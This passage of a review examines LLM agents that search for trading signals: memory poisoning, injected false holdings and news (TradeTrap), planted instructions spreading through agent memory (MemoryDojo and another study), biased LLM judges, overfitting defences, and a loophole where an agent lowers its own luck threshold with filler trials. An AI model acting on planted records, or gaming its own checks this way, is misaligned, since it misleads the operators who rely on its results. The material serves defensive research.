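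Deleting a faulty signal may not remove its influence. AQuA's signal-writing system also stores beliefs, general statements about what works. One is that a price rebound without strong buying tends to fail after traders have had to close futures positions quickly. The record includes an instruction to give such ideas higher priority in later runs. If a belief like this came from a leaked score, it would keep directing the search after someone deleted the signal. Guo and colleagues have not compared AQuA with a version that has no memory, so nobody knows how much its memory helps.

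According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), condensing records can turn a cautious finding into a confident one. A note that a signal "worked in 2023, before costs" might become "this signal works".

The clearest measurements of how errors spread come from outside finance. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave three agents long series of tasks and varied which of its own answers each agent stored. The table shows how often the agents succeeded.

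| What the agent adds to its store | Questions about medical records | Driving | Detecting network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every answer | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Answers a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Answers that match the known solution | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new, because the agents copied old answers to similar tasks, including wrong ones. When Xiong and colleagues replaced the driving agent's retrieved answers with correct ones, its performance improved at once, which supports their explanation. The policy in the last row of the table is the best, but a trading agent can't follow it because nobody knows for certain which signals are real, and a backtest gives only a noisy indication.

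Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, studied an agent that answered the same factual question 150 times. Each time, it read eight records from its store and added its answer as a new one. When nine of the ten starting records were false, 173 of 220 runs ended with false records making up more than half of the store. The agent mostly recovered in 39 runs, and few runs ended in between.

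The experiment usually started from an invented fact, which the model couldn't check against its own knowledge. With real facts, models copied a unanimous false answer 71% of the time when they knew little about the subject and 41% when they knew more. A newly invented trading signal is closer to a subject the model knows little about. However, a trading agent also receives backtest results, which the agent in this experiment did not, so the experiment shows how copying works rather than how often it ruins a store of signals.

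Chen and colleagues also tried a filter that admitted a new record only if it agreed with the existing ones. This made the problem worse because, once most records were false, the filter rejected corrections. The share of false records rose to about 99% for every model. A judge that compares new signals with past successes, as in QuantAgent, could make a similar mistake.

### Signals that stop working

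A record can also be accurate when the agent writes it but become misleading later. Investors call the gradual loss of a signal's predictive power alpha decay. *AlphaAgent* (Tang, Mai and colleagues, 2025) gives two causes. An overfitted signal appears to decay because it never worked, while a real one weakens when too many investors trade on it. The paper argues that language models make this crowding worse by proposing well-known ideas.

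Their system, AlphaAgent, therefore favours formulas that are short, match a stated economic idea and differ from known signals. To measure the difference, a program turns each formula into a tree of operations and finds the largest branch it shares with any formula in a library. For example, rank(close/open) × volume and rank(close/open) − rank(high) share the branch rank(close/open), which has four parts: the ranking, the division and the two prices.

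The check compares how formulas are written, so it can miss that two different formulas produce the same trades. For example, ranking shares by close/open gives the same order as ranking them by log(close) − log(open), but the formulas have different expression trees. The check also can't detect crowding in signals that other firms keep secret.

Tang and colleagues tracked signals for mid-sized Chinese companies over five years. The information coefficients of three older approaches started between 0.022 and 0.036 and fell to about zero, while those of 15 AlphaAgent signals stayed near 0.02. In the test period from 2021 to 2024, AlphaAgent beat the market after costs by 11.0% a year in China and 8.7% in the United States.

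These good results don't establish that originality slows decay. When Tang and colleagues removed the three constraints, the share of signals with exceptionally high returns fell from 29% to 16%, but that comparison measures how many strong signals the agent finds, not how long they last. A direct test would follow signals written with and without the originality check for several years.

The evidence from the United States is also weaker than the evidence from China. AlphaAgent's ICIR, which measures how consistent its daily predictions were, was 0.194 in China and 0.055 in the United States. If days are independent, the t-statistics over the test period are about 6.0 for China and 1.7 for the United States.

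An agent that stores a signal with its original score cannot tell when the signal has weakened. The predictors that McLean and Pontiff followed had lower returns after publication, but a record written before then would still show the earlier, higher return.

### False news, trades and holdings

Someone may also alter the information an agent reads. *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two agents by replaying one month of prices for about 100 large US companies. One agent chose freely among its tools, and the other followed a fixed sequence of analysis, decision and trade. Each started with $5,000 and paid no trading costs.

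In one test, the researchers added fake trades to the records the agents used to work out what they owned. In another, they left the trading record intact but gave the agents false reports of their current holdings. The table compares normal runs with altered ones. Capital invested is an average over the month, and drawdown is the largest fall from a previous peak.

| False information | Agent | Return | Capital invested | Drawdown |
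|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past trades | Free choice | 7.8% → 1.9% | 75% → 59% | 2.3% → 3.4% |
| Past trades | Fixed sequence | 1.0% → −0.2% | 24% → 31% | 1.5% → 1.7% |
| Current holdings | Free choice | 7.8% → 9.8% | 75% → 88% | 2.3% → 3.1% |
| Current holdings | Fixed sequence | 0.9% → −61.0% | 21% → 647% | 1.6% → 92.0% |

The largest loss came from an agent whose trading rules still worked as designed. The false report always showed that the agent owned a certain share, so it kept selling. Because the simulation allowed short selling, the agent built up a short position several times the size of the account while the market rose.

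The other agent received the opposite report, that it owned none of a stock, and kept buying it. Its return improved because prices went up, so an operator who watched only profits would not have noticed that its largest holding had grown from 39% to 63% of the portfolio.

The Sharpe ratio could mislead an operator too. The account that lost 61% had a ratio of 1.98, probably because a few huge daily gains raised its average daily return. For example, an 80% loss one day and a 200% gain the next average +60% a day but leave the account 40% smaller.

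False news also reduced the free-choice agent's return, from 11.6% with genuine news to 5.3% when the researchers replaced some of it with invented stories. In a further test with false prices, this agent sold everything. It did nothing the next day because it still counted nine Apple shares among its holdings, although nobody had altered the record of what it owned.

One month of trading is too short to measure the smaller effects reliably. Even the fixed-sequence agent's normal return differed slightly between tests. The 61% loss is too large to be ordinary variation, and the repeated selling explains it.

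### Which memory designs are most exposed

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) compared five memory designs. They placed one unwanted instruction in material that an agent read during an office, travel, banking or messaging task, then measured how often the instruction influenced later tasks. The last column shows the effect after they refined the instruction's wording for each design.

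| Memory system | What it stores | Later tasks that retrieved the instruction | Later tasks affected | Affected after refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 90% | 21% | 44% |
| Memora | Facts linked to full episodes | 86% | 20% | 30% |
| Letta | Layers, including a core that stays in view | 65% | 15% | 46% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 57% | 8% | 21% |
| Graphiti | A network of relations | 33% | 8% | 9% |

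Designs that returned whole notes or episodes were generally more exposed. Graphiti often stored the full instruction but returned only short statements about relations, which could omit the instruction. A-MEM and Memora also had high rates with three other language models, and Graphiti had the lowest rate with each of them.

In all five designs, agents acted on the instruction and stored what they had done, which spread the instruction to new records. Yang and colleagues suggest that several matching records can make an instruction look like an established rule. Filling the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations beforehand weakened the effect in every design and eliminated it in Letta.

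How freely an agent writes to its memory also matters. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested two agents that ran on the same language model. Hermes, which saves information readily and loads its memory at the start of every session, stored 67% of the false entries. OpenClaw, which saves less and searches its memory only when it decides to, stored 34%. Of the false entries each agent stored, 65% affected Hermes's later behaviour and 17% affected OpenClaw's.

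The test most relevant to trading used invented records of past successes. Hermes stored 73% of them and OpenClaw 32%. Filters that look for suspicious instructions are a weak defence against such records, which contain no instructions. The best unmodified filter caught 84% of the more obvious attacks but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary information.

None of these experiments used a store of trading signals, so the percentages may not apply to one. Memory that retrieves detailed past episodes can also be more useful, so it is hard to recommend the least exposed design without testing how it affects performance.

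### Safeguards for stored records

The simplest safeguard is to record where each entry came from and when. Dates show which results are old, and sources let an operator find every entry that came from a faulty program. But labels do little on their own. Chen and colleagues found that marking a record's origin changed the outcome only when the mark was related to whether the record was true. If nearly every entry comes from the agent's own backtests, true and false entries will mostly have the same origin label. *Autonomous Research Agents* also raises the possibility of forged labels.

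A list of what each result depends on is more useful. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Tether, a memory system that stores this list with every passed check. If any item on the list later fails, Tether marks the result as unsettled and the agent has to check it again. In trading, the list could name the versions of the price data and code behind a backtest, so that a correction to either would withdraw every signal that relied on it.

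Wang and colleagues tested Tether on simulated software, research and manufacturing projects. When an earlier component had failed, an agent with an ordinary memory still approved 62% of the items that depended on it. With Tether, the agent approved 0.3%, and it needed 37% fewer checks than an agent that checked everything. The error rate rose to between 9% and 22% when the agent learned about the dependencies in one session and did the check in another. Tether also needs some record of the failure, which a decaying signal doesn't produce.

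Re-testing a signal before reuse can detect decay, but it requires new data, which may take a long time to accumulate. At the strength Tang and colleagues report, a set of signals would need about 106 days to reach a t-statistic of 2 in China and more than five years in the United States. Each re-test also counts as another trial, so an agent shouldn't keep testing a failed signal until it passes.

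Checking records early works better than checking them late. Chen and colleagues gave their agent a fixed number of steps that each added a true record. False records took over in 20% of runs when these steps came first, 33% when they were evenly spaced, 40% when they came last and 47% when there were none. A trading agent should therefore test its first few successes most carefully, before it has written variants of them.

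Expiry rules delete records that are old, rarely used or linked to poor results. Xiong and colleagues found that deleting rarely used records shrank the medical agent's store from 1,012 records to 302 without reducing its accuracy. Deleting records that had led to poor answers helped when the evaluator knew the correct solution. When the evaluator was a language model, this kind of deletion lowered the network agent's accuracy from 61% to 53%.

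Recent profit is also an unreliable guide to whether a signal works. A signal with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 loses money in about 27% of years, while a worthless one makes money in half of them before costs. Retesting an old signal is safer than deleting it, and keeping the record also preserves the count of trials.

An agent's holdings can be checked more reliably, by comparing them with a broker's records. In the false-holdings tests, the true trading record was correct throughout, so comparing it with the agent's reported position before each order would have exposed the error immediately. Yan and colleagues call for this kind of verification but didn't test it. It wouldn't work for signals, because no outside record can confirm that a signal is real.

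Finally, an agent can keep hypotheses and confirmed results in separate stores. *Ground Truth First* (2026) describes Veracium, a general memory library that works similarly. It presents claims supported only by outside sources as unverified, and a record that combines several sources gets the trust level of the weakest one. It also keeps old values when new ones replace them.

For trading signals, the benefit depends on what counts as confirmation. In the example of 1,000 candidates, if the agent stored every signal that passed one test, 17% of the stored signals would be real. If the agent could use a signal as a template only after it had passed a second test on new data, 67% of its templates would be real.

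## How scores and reviews shape what the agent learns

An agent uses feedback on its last idea to help choose the next one. The feedback can be a language model's review, a backtest score or the profit from real trades.

### Opinion, backtest and profit

| Feedback | What it measures | Time per answer | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's review | Whether a model finds the signal convincing | Seconds | Bias of unknown size |
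| Backtest score | Simulated returns on past prices | Seconds to minutes | Luck in one fixed period |
| Realised profit | Money made after all costs | Months to years | Luck in the live period |

The cost difference that Wang and colleagues described between QuantAgent's judge and its market test has almost disappeared for simple strategies on daily prices. In Gençay's searches, described below, GPT-4.1 wrote, tested and reviewed a candidate in less than a minute, for about two cents in model calls. A judge can still save data if, unlike QuantAgent's, it doesn't read past scores, because its reviews then contain no information about the search period.

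An AI judge can be very consistent. In *ValueBlindBench* (Chang, Zhu and Chen, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each of 1,100 investment explanations three times, and differences between the repeats made up only 1.3% of the total variation in its scores. But repeating a biased review doesn't remove the bias, and the size of that bias is unknown until someone tests the judge.

A backtest of fixed code gives the same result every time, but an agent that calls a language model for each trade adds randomness. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, found that two runs of the same model with different random seeds ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. Realised profit is as noisy as the result of a backtest of the same length, but the agent can't have fitted its signal to prices that didn't exist when it chose the signal.

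### What a judge's approval means

Many judges check only whether the code implements the idea. *QuantCode-Bench* (2026) uses such a judge because a program can run and place trades but still implement the wrong strategy. For example, the program might compare two moving averages when the task asked for a rule based on the relative strength index, which compares a share's recent gains with its recent losses.

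A judge that checks whether code matches an idea does not test whether the idea makes money. If the idea is to buy companies whose names begin with A, a short program can do this perfectly, and the judge should give it full marks. The check is still useful because a knowledge base stores each idea beside its score. If the code does something else, the agent learns a false lesson about an idea it never tested.

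Other judges assess the idea itself. *AlphaEval* (2025) has GPT-4o rate formulas from 50 to 100 for how well they fit the logic of financial markets. These ratings may favour familiar formulas, which other investors are more likely to be using already. *Alpha-R1* (2025), which trains a model to select signals, adds a judge's score for consistent reasoning to the reward but states that the judge doesn't verify profitability.

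A judge may also reward the wrong qualities. Chang and colleagues had three models score explanations of simulated trades from 1 to 5. Correct explanations of at most 60 tokens, or roughly 45 words, scored 2.81 points lower than ordinary ones. This bias appeared even though the three judges agreed well overall. An agent that keeps revising until such a judge approves would learn to write longer explanations.

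### Training on returns and reviews

Feedback can also change the language model itself. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-R1*, trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to choose Chinese shares from market news. One version learned only from the shares' returns over the next ten days, measured against an index. Another used a judge's score s, between 0 and 1, for how well the evidence, reasoning and decision fitted together:

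reward after a gain = return × (0.5 + s)

reward after a loss = return × (2 − s)

A 4% gain therefore counts as 6% with perfect reasoning and 2% with the worst. A 4% loss counts as 4% or 8%.

The training data ended in June 2025, and the table covers the following four months. The returns are averages over five seeds.

| Training | Return, China | Consistency score, China | Return, United States |
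|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.6% | 0.90 | 16.9% |
| Returns only | 37.6% | 0.44 | 12.6% |
| Returns adjusted by the judge | 37.8% | 0.97 | 15.3% |

Training on returns alone raised profits in China but made the model's explanations much less consistent with its evidence and decisions. Adding the judge to training fixed the explanations and left Chinese profits almost unchanged. In the United States, both trained versions earned less than the untrained model. The gap between the two trained versions is small enough to be chance, so there is little evidence that the judge improved the trades themselves.

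The exact formula matters too. When Sun and colleagues simply multiplied the return by s, poor reasoning reduced the penalty for a loss. The resulting model scored 0.71 for consistency on profitable decisions and 0.58 on losing ones.

### QuantAgent's three soldiers

The appendix to QuantAgent includes three drafts of one trading signal, with the judge's comments. The signal is based on the idea that three rising days in a row show strong buying pressure. This chart pattern is named "three advancing white soldiers" in the code.

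The code has to compare each day with the two days before it. In pandas, the Python library it uses, shift(1) lines up each day with the previous day's value. The first two drafts use shift(−1) and shift(−2), which line up each day with values from later days.

| Day | Close | shift(1) | shift(−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 10 | blank | 11 |
| Tuesday | 11 | 10 | 12 |
| Wednesday | 12 | 11 | blank |

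As printed, the first draft would return 0 for every share on every day, even after a perfect three-soldiers pattern, if QuantAgent's framework supplies exactly the four days the draft requests. The draft looks for the pattern only on the last row of its data, and the framework uses only the last row of the output. That row has no later day, so shift(−1) leaves a blank there, and in pandas a greater-than comparison with a blank is false. If the framework supplied more days, the code would stop with an error because it would compare series of different lengths.

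The second draft would stop with an error in any case, because it uses a whole column where Python needs a single true or false. The judge flagged this and suggested requiring every row to be true. That would have prevented the error, but the blanks would have made the condition always false.

The judge rejected both drafts without commenting on the negative shifts. In its first review, it criticized the signal for returning only 0 or 1, when the signal could only have returned 0. The third draft happened to replace the shifts with differences from the previous day, which removed the problem, and the judge approved it.

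The printed code is therefore not evidence that QuantAgent's tests used future prices. The first two drafts couldn't detect the pattern they were meant to find. If the first draft had reached the market test, the knowledge base might have recorded the idea as a failure even though nobody had tested it.

The same comparisons would be dangerous in a backtest that processes a whole price history at once, because they would select shares whose closing prices were about to fall on each of the next two days. A system that tries every signal in both directions, as AQuA does, would keep the reversed version and record a large but false success.

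The judge also approved its own suggestion. The original idea doesn't involve trading volume. In its first review, the judge proposed adding volume as one possible measure of strength, and in its final review it praised rising volume as crucial to the pattern. The appendix gives no market result for the approved signal.

### Planted errors and false alarms

That judge ran on a model from early 2024. Some later models find errors well, but they can also report errors that aren't there. In *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?*, Ulesov, Smirnov and colleagues (2026) wrote 48 pairs of backtests. In each pair, one backtest had a planted flaw, such as look-ahead, a list of only surviving companies or unrealistic trading costs, and the other was a clean control that differed only in that detail.

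Four models reviewed the code. The table shows their results when the prompt listed the possible flaws and warned that clean backtests were common.

| Model | Flawed backtests detected | Clean backtests wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 87.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100% | 17% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 79% |

A detection rate alone would make GPT-4o mini look as good as DeepSeek. If 10 of 100 backtests contained a flaw, GPT-4o mini would flag all 10 along with about 71 clean ones, so only one warning in eight would be right.

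The prompt mattered as much as the model. Without the list or the warning, DeepSeek detected 73% of the flaws in code and flagged 94% of the clean controls. With the list alone, it detected every flaw and flagged 21% of the controls. Under the full prompt, asking it to act as a sceptical reviewer raised its false alarm rate from 0% to 10%. When asked to act as a risk manager, it flagged 13% of the controls and missed two real flaws.

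False alarms can waste time and lead an agent to damage its code. Most of them flagged a legitimate safeguard. For instance, one review flagged unrealistic costs and cited the line that charged 10 basis points per trade. An agent that acted on this review might remove the line.

Without the list, DeepSeek still found all six look-ahead errors in code, but only one of six cases where the code prepared its inputs using the whole sample. Missing those cases may do less harm than missing look-ahead errors, since normalising over the whole sample had little effect on most of the models Zhang and colleagues tested.

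The benchmark is small and artificial, and in its printed look-ahead example the offending variable is named "future_ret". There were no false alarms in 48 controls, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7%. Ulesov and colleagues had no human reviewers for comparison, and the four models are small and cheap compared with the best of 2026.

Ordinary programs can catch some of these errors more reliably. *SysTradeBench* (2026) automatically scans code for negative shifts, a check that would have flagged the first two three-soldiers drafts. In *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026), a judge considers whether a lack of trades points to a coding error, which is a useful question to ask about the first of those drafts. The judge can't overrule a failed validation or backtest.

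### How repeated scoring teaches accidents

Even a backtest without errors becomes misleading if an agent consults it often enough. The agent learns a little about chance patterns in the data from each score and uses that information to design its next candidate.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, used random numbers to show that a score on held-out cases can be misleading if those cases also helped choose the variables. They generated 10,000 variables and an unrelated yes-or-no outcome, with 10,000 cases for the search and another 10,000 held out. A simulated analyst kept the variables that correlated with the outcome in the same direction in both sets, and combined 500 of them into a single prediction. Its true accuracy was 50%, but it scored over 63% on the held-out cases.

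This result comes from combining many small chance correlations. A variable passed only if its correlation with the outcome was at least 0.01 in both sets, and those that passed averaged about 0.015. Predictions from one such variable are correct about 50.6% of the time. Combining 500 of them multiplies this advantage by 500 but multiplies the noise only by √500, or about 22. The combined prediction is therefore 0.34 standard deviations better than guessing, which corresponds to an accuracy of 63%.

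Lucky results can add up in the same way when an agent selects trading signals. If the agent tests signals one by one on the same held-out period and combines those that pass, the portfolio may look excellent in that period even if every signal is worthless.

### Releasing less information

Using a new held-out set for every step would solve this, but new market history accumulates slowly. Dwork and colleagues instead propose a reusable holdout, which lets the agent consult the held-out data only through a program.

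The program compares each candidate's score on the search data with its held-out score. If the two are close, it reports only that they are close. Otherwise it returns the held-out score with random noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. It stops returning results when the budget runs out.

Suppose the tolerance is about 4 percentage points. If a signal is right 54% of the time in the search period and 52% in the held-out period, the agent receives a confirmation and never sees the 52%. If the figures are 58% and 50%, the agent receives an answer near 50%, which uses one unit of the budget.

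Dwork and colleagues also show why fewer possible answers mean less overfitting. Suppose any candidate fixed in advance has a one-in-a-million chance of looking good by accident. After ten yes-or-no answers, an agent could have received any of 1,024 sequences of answers, each of which could lead to a different candidate. The chance that its final choice looks good by accident is therefore at most 1,024 in a million, or about 0.1%. After 20 answers, this limit exceeds 100%, so it no longer rules out overfitting.

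Capping the number of failures keeps the number of possible sequences small. If at most two of 100 answers can be failures, only 5,051 sequences are possible, and the limit is 0.5%. A score with five decimal places can take 100,000 values, so two such scores allow ten billion sequences.

In the random-number experiment, the reusable holdout prevented the false 63% accuracy. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the variables informative, the analyst could still build a good predictor with it.

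Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a simpler rule for machine-learning competitions, where teams repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores. A team sees a new score, rounded to the nearest step, only if it beats the team's previous best by at least a set step. Otherwise the team sees its previous best again. If the scores were Sharpe ratios, the step 0.10 and the previous best 0.80, a candidate scoring 0.86 would be reported as 0.80 and one scoring 0.93 as 0.90.

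Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder against a team that submits random guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and then submits their majority vote. If the team sees every score, 1,000 random submissions on 4,000 cases should give the vote an apparent accuracy of about 61%, by the same arithmetic as above. With the Ladder, the bias stayed small. The rule also barely changed the ranking when they applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a photo-quality contest, so honest competitors lost little. However, full scores had caused little overfitting in that contest.

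The guarantees are weaker for trading. Both methods assume that the data points are independent draws from a source that doesn't change, which isn't true of market days. They also need a lot of data. For 100 submissions and 1,000 held-out days, the Ladder's error limit is about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, before multiplying by an unspecified constant. A useful daily signal might be right only 52% of the time, and a limit that large can't distinguish it from a worthless one. Releasing less information is still sensible, but it doesn't guarantee a valid result.

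### A luck threshold inside the search

Gençay changed the agent's target. Researchers usually correct for luck after a search, as Gençay did in an earlier study. In the newer system, after every trial, a program recalculates the best Sharpe ratio expected from N worthless strategies. A candidate succeeds only if it beats both this threshold and the previous best. The program checks the winner again at the end and reports no discovery if the winner fails.

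An agent can lower this threshold by adding mediocre trials. The threshold is the spread of the Sharpe ratios so far, multiplied by the factor K(N), which grows with the number of trials. If the next trial scores exactly the average of the first N, the sum of squared deviations stays the same, but the variance formula now divides it by N instead of N − 1, so the spread shrinks by a fraction of about 1/(2N).

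K(N) grows roughly like √(2 ln N), so the extra trial raises it by a fraction of about 1/(2N ln N). Together, the two effects give

relative change in threshold ≈ −(1/(2N)) × (1 − 1/ln N)

This is negative whenever N is at least 3. At 30 trials, the spread shrinks by 1.7% and K rises by 0.5%, so the threshold falls by about 1.2%. By the same approximation, any new trial that scores within 0.84 standard deviations of the average would also lower the threshold at that point.

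The effect grows with repetition. In this hypothetical search, 30 trials have a spread of 0.40 and the best strategy has a Sharpe ratio of 0.75. The agent then adds 30 slight variations of an average strategy.

| Stage | Spread used | K(N) | Threshold | Does 0.75 pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 30 trials | 0.40 | 2.07 | 0.83 | No |
| After 60, no defence | 0.28 | 2.35 | 0.66 | Yes |
| After 60, variance floor of 0.12 | 0.35 | 2.35 | 0.81 | No |
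| After 60, threshold that never falls | – | – | 0.83 | No |

The 30 variations provide no new evidence about the best strategy and only make the role of luck look smaller. If the agent had instead tried 30 new, independent, worthless strategies, the spread would have stayed near 0.40 and the threshold would have risen to about 0.94.

The last two rows show Gençay's defences. One is a variance floor, which keeps the variance in the formula from falling below 0.12, a value Gençay set using earlier searches. The other keeps the threshold at its highest level so far. It blocks the loophole more completely but makes exploration risky, because an unusual candidate can raise the threshold permanently. An agent with a promising strategy might therefore use its remaining trials on filler that won't raise the threshold.

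Gençay also uses the full number of trials in the threshold, because near-copies would otherwise lower it twice.

To test the defences, Gençay inserted 30 near-average trials into 12 recorded searches. The threshold fell by a median of 0.18 with no defence and 0.05 with the variance floor. It is less clear that an agent would exploit the loophole on its own. The share of GPT-4.1's candidates that were near-duplicates of earlier ones was 69% when it was shown a threshold that could fall, 65% when it was shown only ordinary results, and 64% when it was shown a threshold that couldn't fall. Each figure comes from only three searches, so the differences may be due to chance.

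### What the 53 searches found

The searches used GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5, and most were about 100 candidates long. Most covered 453 US shares, with 2017 to 2021 as the search period and 2022 to 2025 held out.

All 16 searches without the threshold reported a strategy, but only one of the 37 searches with it certified one. Gençay also tested each search's selected strategy on the held-out data, whether or not it was certified. Every 95% interval for the Sharpe ratio included zero. The certified strategy had a held-out ratio of 0.58, with an interval from −0.29 to 1.54.

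The threshold didn't help the agents find better strategies, but it nearly always stopped them from presenting weak evidence as a discovery. If each search had saved its reported result to a knowledge base, the 16 searches without the threshold would have added 16 supposed successes, while the 37 searches with it would have added only one.

Some of the 36 rejected strategies may still have been good. The intervals around their held-out Sharpe ratios typically extended about 0.9 in either direction, so they rule out only large profits. With the variance floor, the threshold after 100 trials is at least 0.88. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 would reach that level in only about 27% of five-year search periods. In three exploratory searches that also used company accounts, the agents certified no strategies, although some had held-out ratios of up to 0.77. Gençay didn't plant any real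 patterns in the data, so the study can't measure how often the threshold rejects a good strategy.

The threshold was also stricter in practice than its formula implies. The best of 100 independent worthless strategies would exceed it about 43% of the time, but only one of the 37 searches certified anything, probably because their candidates were so similar.

An agent can also use the threshold to decide when to stop searching. One rule ended the search once the threshold had stayed at or above the best result for three trials in a row. In three searches with GPT-4.1, this happened after 8 or 9 trials, at a cost of about $0.10 instead of $1.80. As in the full-length searches, no strategy was certified and the held-out intervals included zero. Stopping early saves money when there is nothing to find, but if real signals are rare, a search of nine candidates will usually miss them.

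## Research systems that restrict the agent and lock the test data

A luck threshold corrects for the number of trials, but it can't stop an agent from assuming lower trading costs, looking at the held-out data or writing code that reads future prices. Several research systems published in 2026 prevent this by having people fix the test in advance, so that the agent can only propose ideas to run through it.

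### The shared design

The researcher first fixes the data, the dates of each period, the trading costs and the rules for accepting a signal. *From Hypotheses to Factors* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) keeps these settings in a configuration file that the agent can't change during a search. Otherwise, a person or the agent could decide that a trading cost of 3 basis points is more realistic than 5, and so accept a signal that fails at 5.

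The agent then proposes signals by filling in a form or combining approved operations, such as averaging a value over the past 20 days or ranking all shares by it, instead of writing Python code. If each operation uses only data that was already available, every combination of them does too. An agent with these restrictions couldn't have written the negative shifts in QuantAgent's three-soldiers drafts.

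Bai and Bian (2026), in *QBX*, describe a program that checks signals for future data before any backtest. For each step of a signal, it calculates how many days after the simulated date the result becomes known. After the close, today's price counts as 0, the price five days ago as −5 and tomorrow's price as +1. A step that combines several values takes the highest number, so today's price divided by tomorrow's counts as +1. The program rejects any signal with a step above 0.

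The check rejected all six look-ahead errors that Bai and Bian planted. Splitting the data into earlier and later periods caught none of them, because a signal that uses future data does well in both. Only 2 of 1,151 formulas from language models had such errors, but a search that keeps the highest-scoring formulas is likely to keep those two. The check relies on correct publication dates in the source data.

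The system also keeps the trial ledger, so the count doesn't depend on anyone's memory or honesty. Someone still has to decide what counts as one trial. When Bai and Bian ran their own version of another signal-writing system, its 1,000 proposals contained 250 distinct signals. Counting all 1,000 instead of 250 raises the luck threshold by about 15%, if the spread of the results stays the same.

The agent cannot access the held-out data until the search has ended and the researcher has chosen a strategy. The system then opens the data once. If the strategy fails, nobody can adjust it and try again on the same dates, because that would turn the held-out period into a second search period.

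Pre-registration means writing down a hypothesis and its pass mark before running any test. The luck threshold for a single registered hypothesis is zero, as long as the researcher didn't choose it from several tested versions. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) tried 35 overlapping definitions of a possible advantage. One cleared zero, which is about what chance would produce. Their rule is now to register one definition in advance or report them all. Registration is weaker evidence when the hypothesis comes from a language model, because the model may have been trained on text about what worked in the test years.

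Walk-forward testing gets more use out of a limited history. A researcher might fit a strategy on 2015 to 2018 and test it on 2019, then fit it on 2016 to 2019 and test it on 2020, and so on. Nguyen, Nguyen and Pham (2026), in *AlgoXpert Alpha Research Framework*, leave a gap between each fitting period and its test, because a 60-day average on the first test day would otherwise consist mostly of data from the fitting period. They require a strategy to pass a set share of the test windows and reject it outright after a severe loss. If it survives, they lock its settings for a final held-out test. Repeating the procedure with a changed strategy counts as another trial.

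Few studies use these safeguards, although they are often recommended. *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (Zhang, 2026) audited 75 papers that tested language models in trading and found that only five included all three of trading costs, a control for leaked information and a count of trials.

### Approved tools and a trial ledger

Gencay built a system of this kind before running the 53 searches described above. The agent builds a strategy by calling tools that add an input (such as the return over the past 252 days), combine inputs into a score, or turn scores into a portfolio. Each tool checks the request immediately and, if the request is invalid, returns an error message the model can act on. With this feedback, 99 of 100 proposals from GPT-4.1 were valid. In a comparison run without it, the system rejected all 60 proposals because they used invalid input names or settings.

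The main tests used the same 453 US shares, with data from 2022 to 2025 held out. The agent could trade the 200 shares with the highest recent trading volume. The costs included commissions, bid-ask spreads, fees for borrowing shares and the price changes that large orders cause.

The planted strategy that passed Gencay's corrections for luck, with a deflated Sharpe ratio of 1.00, used the next day's return, an input that the agent's tools don't offer. Testing on the held-out data didn't expose it either. Its Sharpe ratio rose from 34.7 to 51.5 there. Of the system's safeguards, only the restricted vocabulary would have excluded the strategy.

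GPT-4.1 then searched for strategies of its own. The best of about 100 was a contrarian bet based on recent price changes and unusual trading volume. Its Sharpe ratio was 1.69, compared with 1.15 for holding equal amounts of the shares. With 102 trials in the ledger, the luck threshold was 1.21, and the deflated Sharpe ratio was 0.86, below the required 0.95. On the held-out data, the strategy's Sharpe ratio fell to 0.18. It made 4.7% in four years, while holding the shares made 40.8%.

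The probability of backtest overfitting had been only 1%, too low to indicate a problem. Most of the other candidates lost money, so the winner could keep its high rank without being profitable. A search with Claude Sonnet 5 did worse, with its best strategy's ratio falling from 0.44 in the search period to −0.33 on the held-out data.

Five shorter searches with GPT-4.1, of 18 trials each, are harder to interpret. All five ended with the same type of strategy, based on sudden increases in volatility. The strategies all made money on the held-out data, with Sharpe ratios between 0.59 and 0.70 and total returns between 26% and 33%. But their deflated Sharpe ratios were only 0.15 to 0.29, so Gencay considers the strategies unproven.

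That seems right. Three of the strategies were nearly identical and all five traded in the same four years, so they are closer to one success than to five. A ratio of 0.65 over four years has a t-statistic of only 1.3, and simply holding the shares gave a ratio of 0.60.

To find out whether the system could approve anything, Gencay tested it on 39 exchange-traded funds covering shares, bonds, commodities and currencies, with nine held-out years. A fund tracking the S&P 500 had a held-out ratio of 0.85 (95% interval 0.24 to 1.53), and an equal investment in all 39 funds had a ratio of 0.71 (0.07 to 1.46). Gencay certified both because their intervals excluded zero.

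An established trend-following strategy returned 55% over the same nine years but narrowly missed certification, with a ratio of 0.49 and an interval from −0.13 to 1.24. A portfolio with random weights returned 23%, so a profit on held-out data is not enough to demonstrate skill.

The certified funds faced an easier test than the agent's strategies. The S&P 500 fund had a ratio of 0.42 in the ten search years, which gives a score of about 0.91 by the usual formula, even with a luck threshold of zero. The fund would therefore have failed a rule that required a score of 0.95 in the search period.

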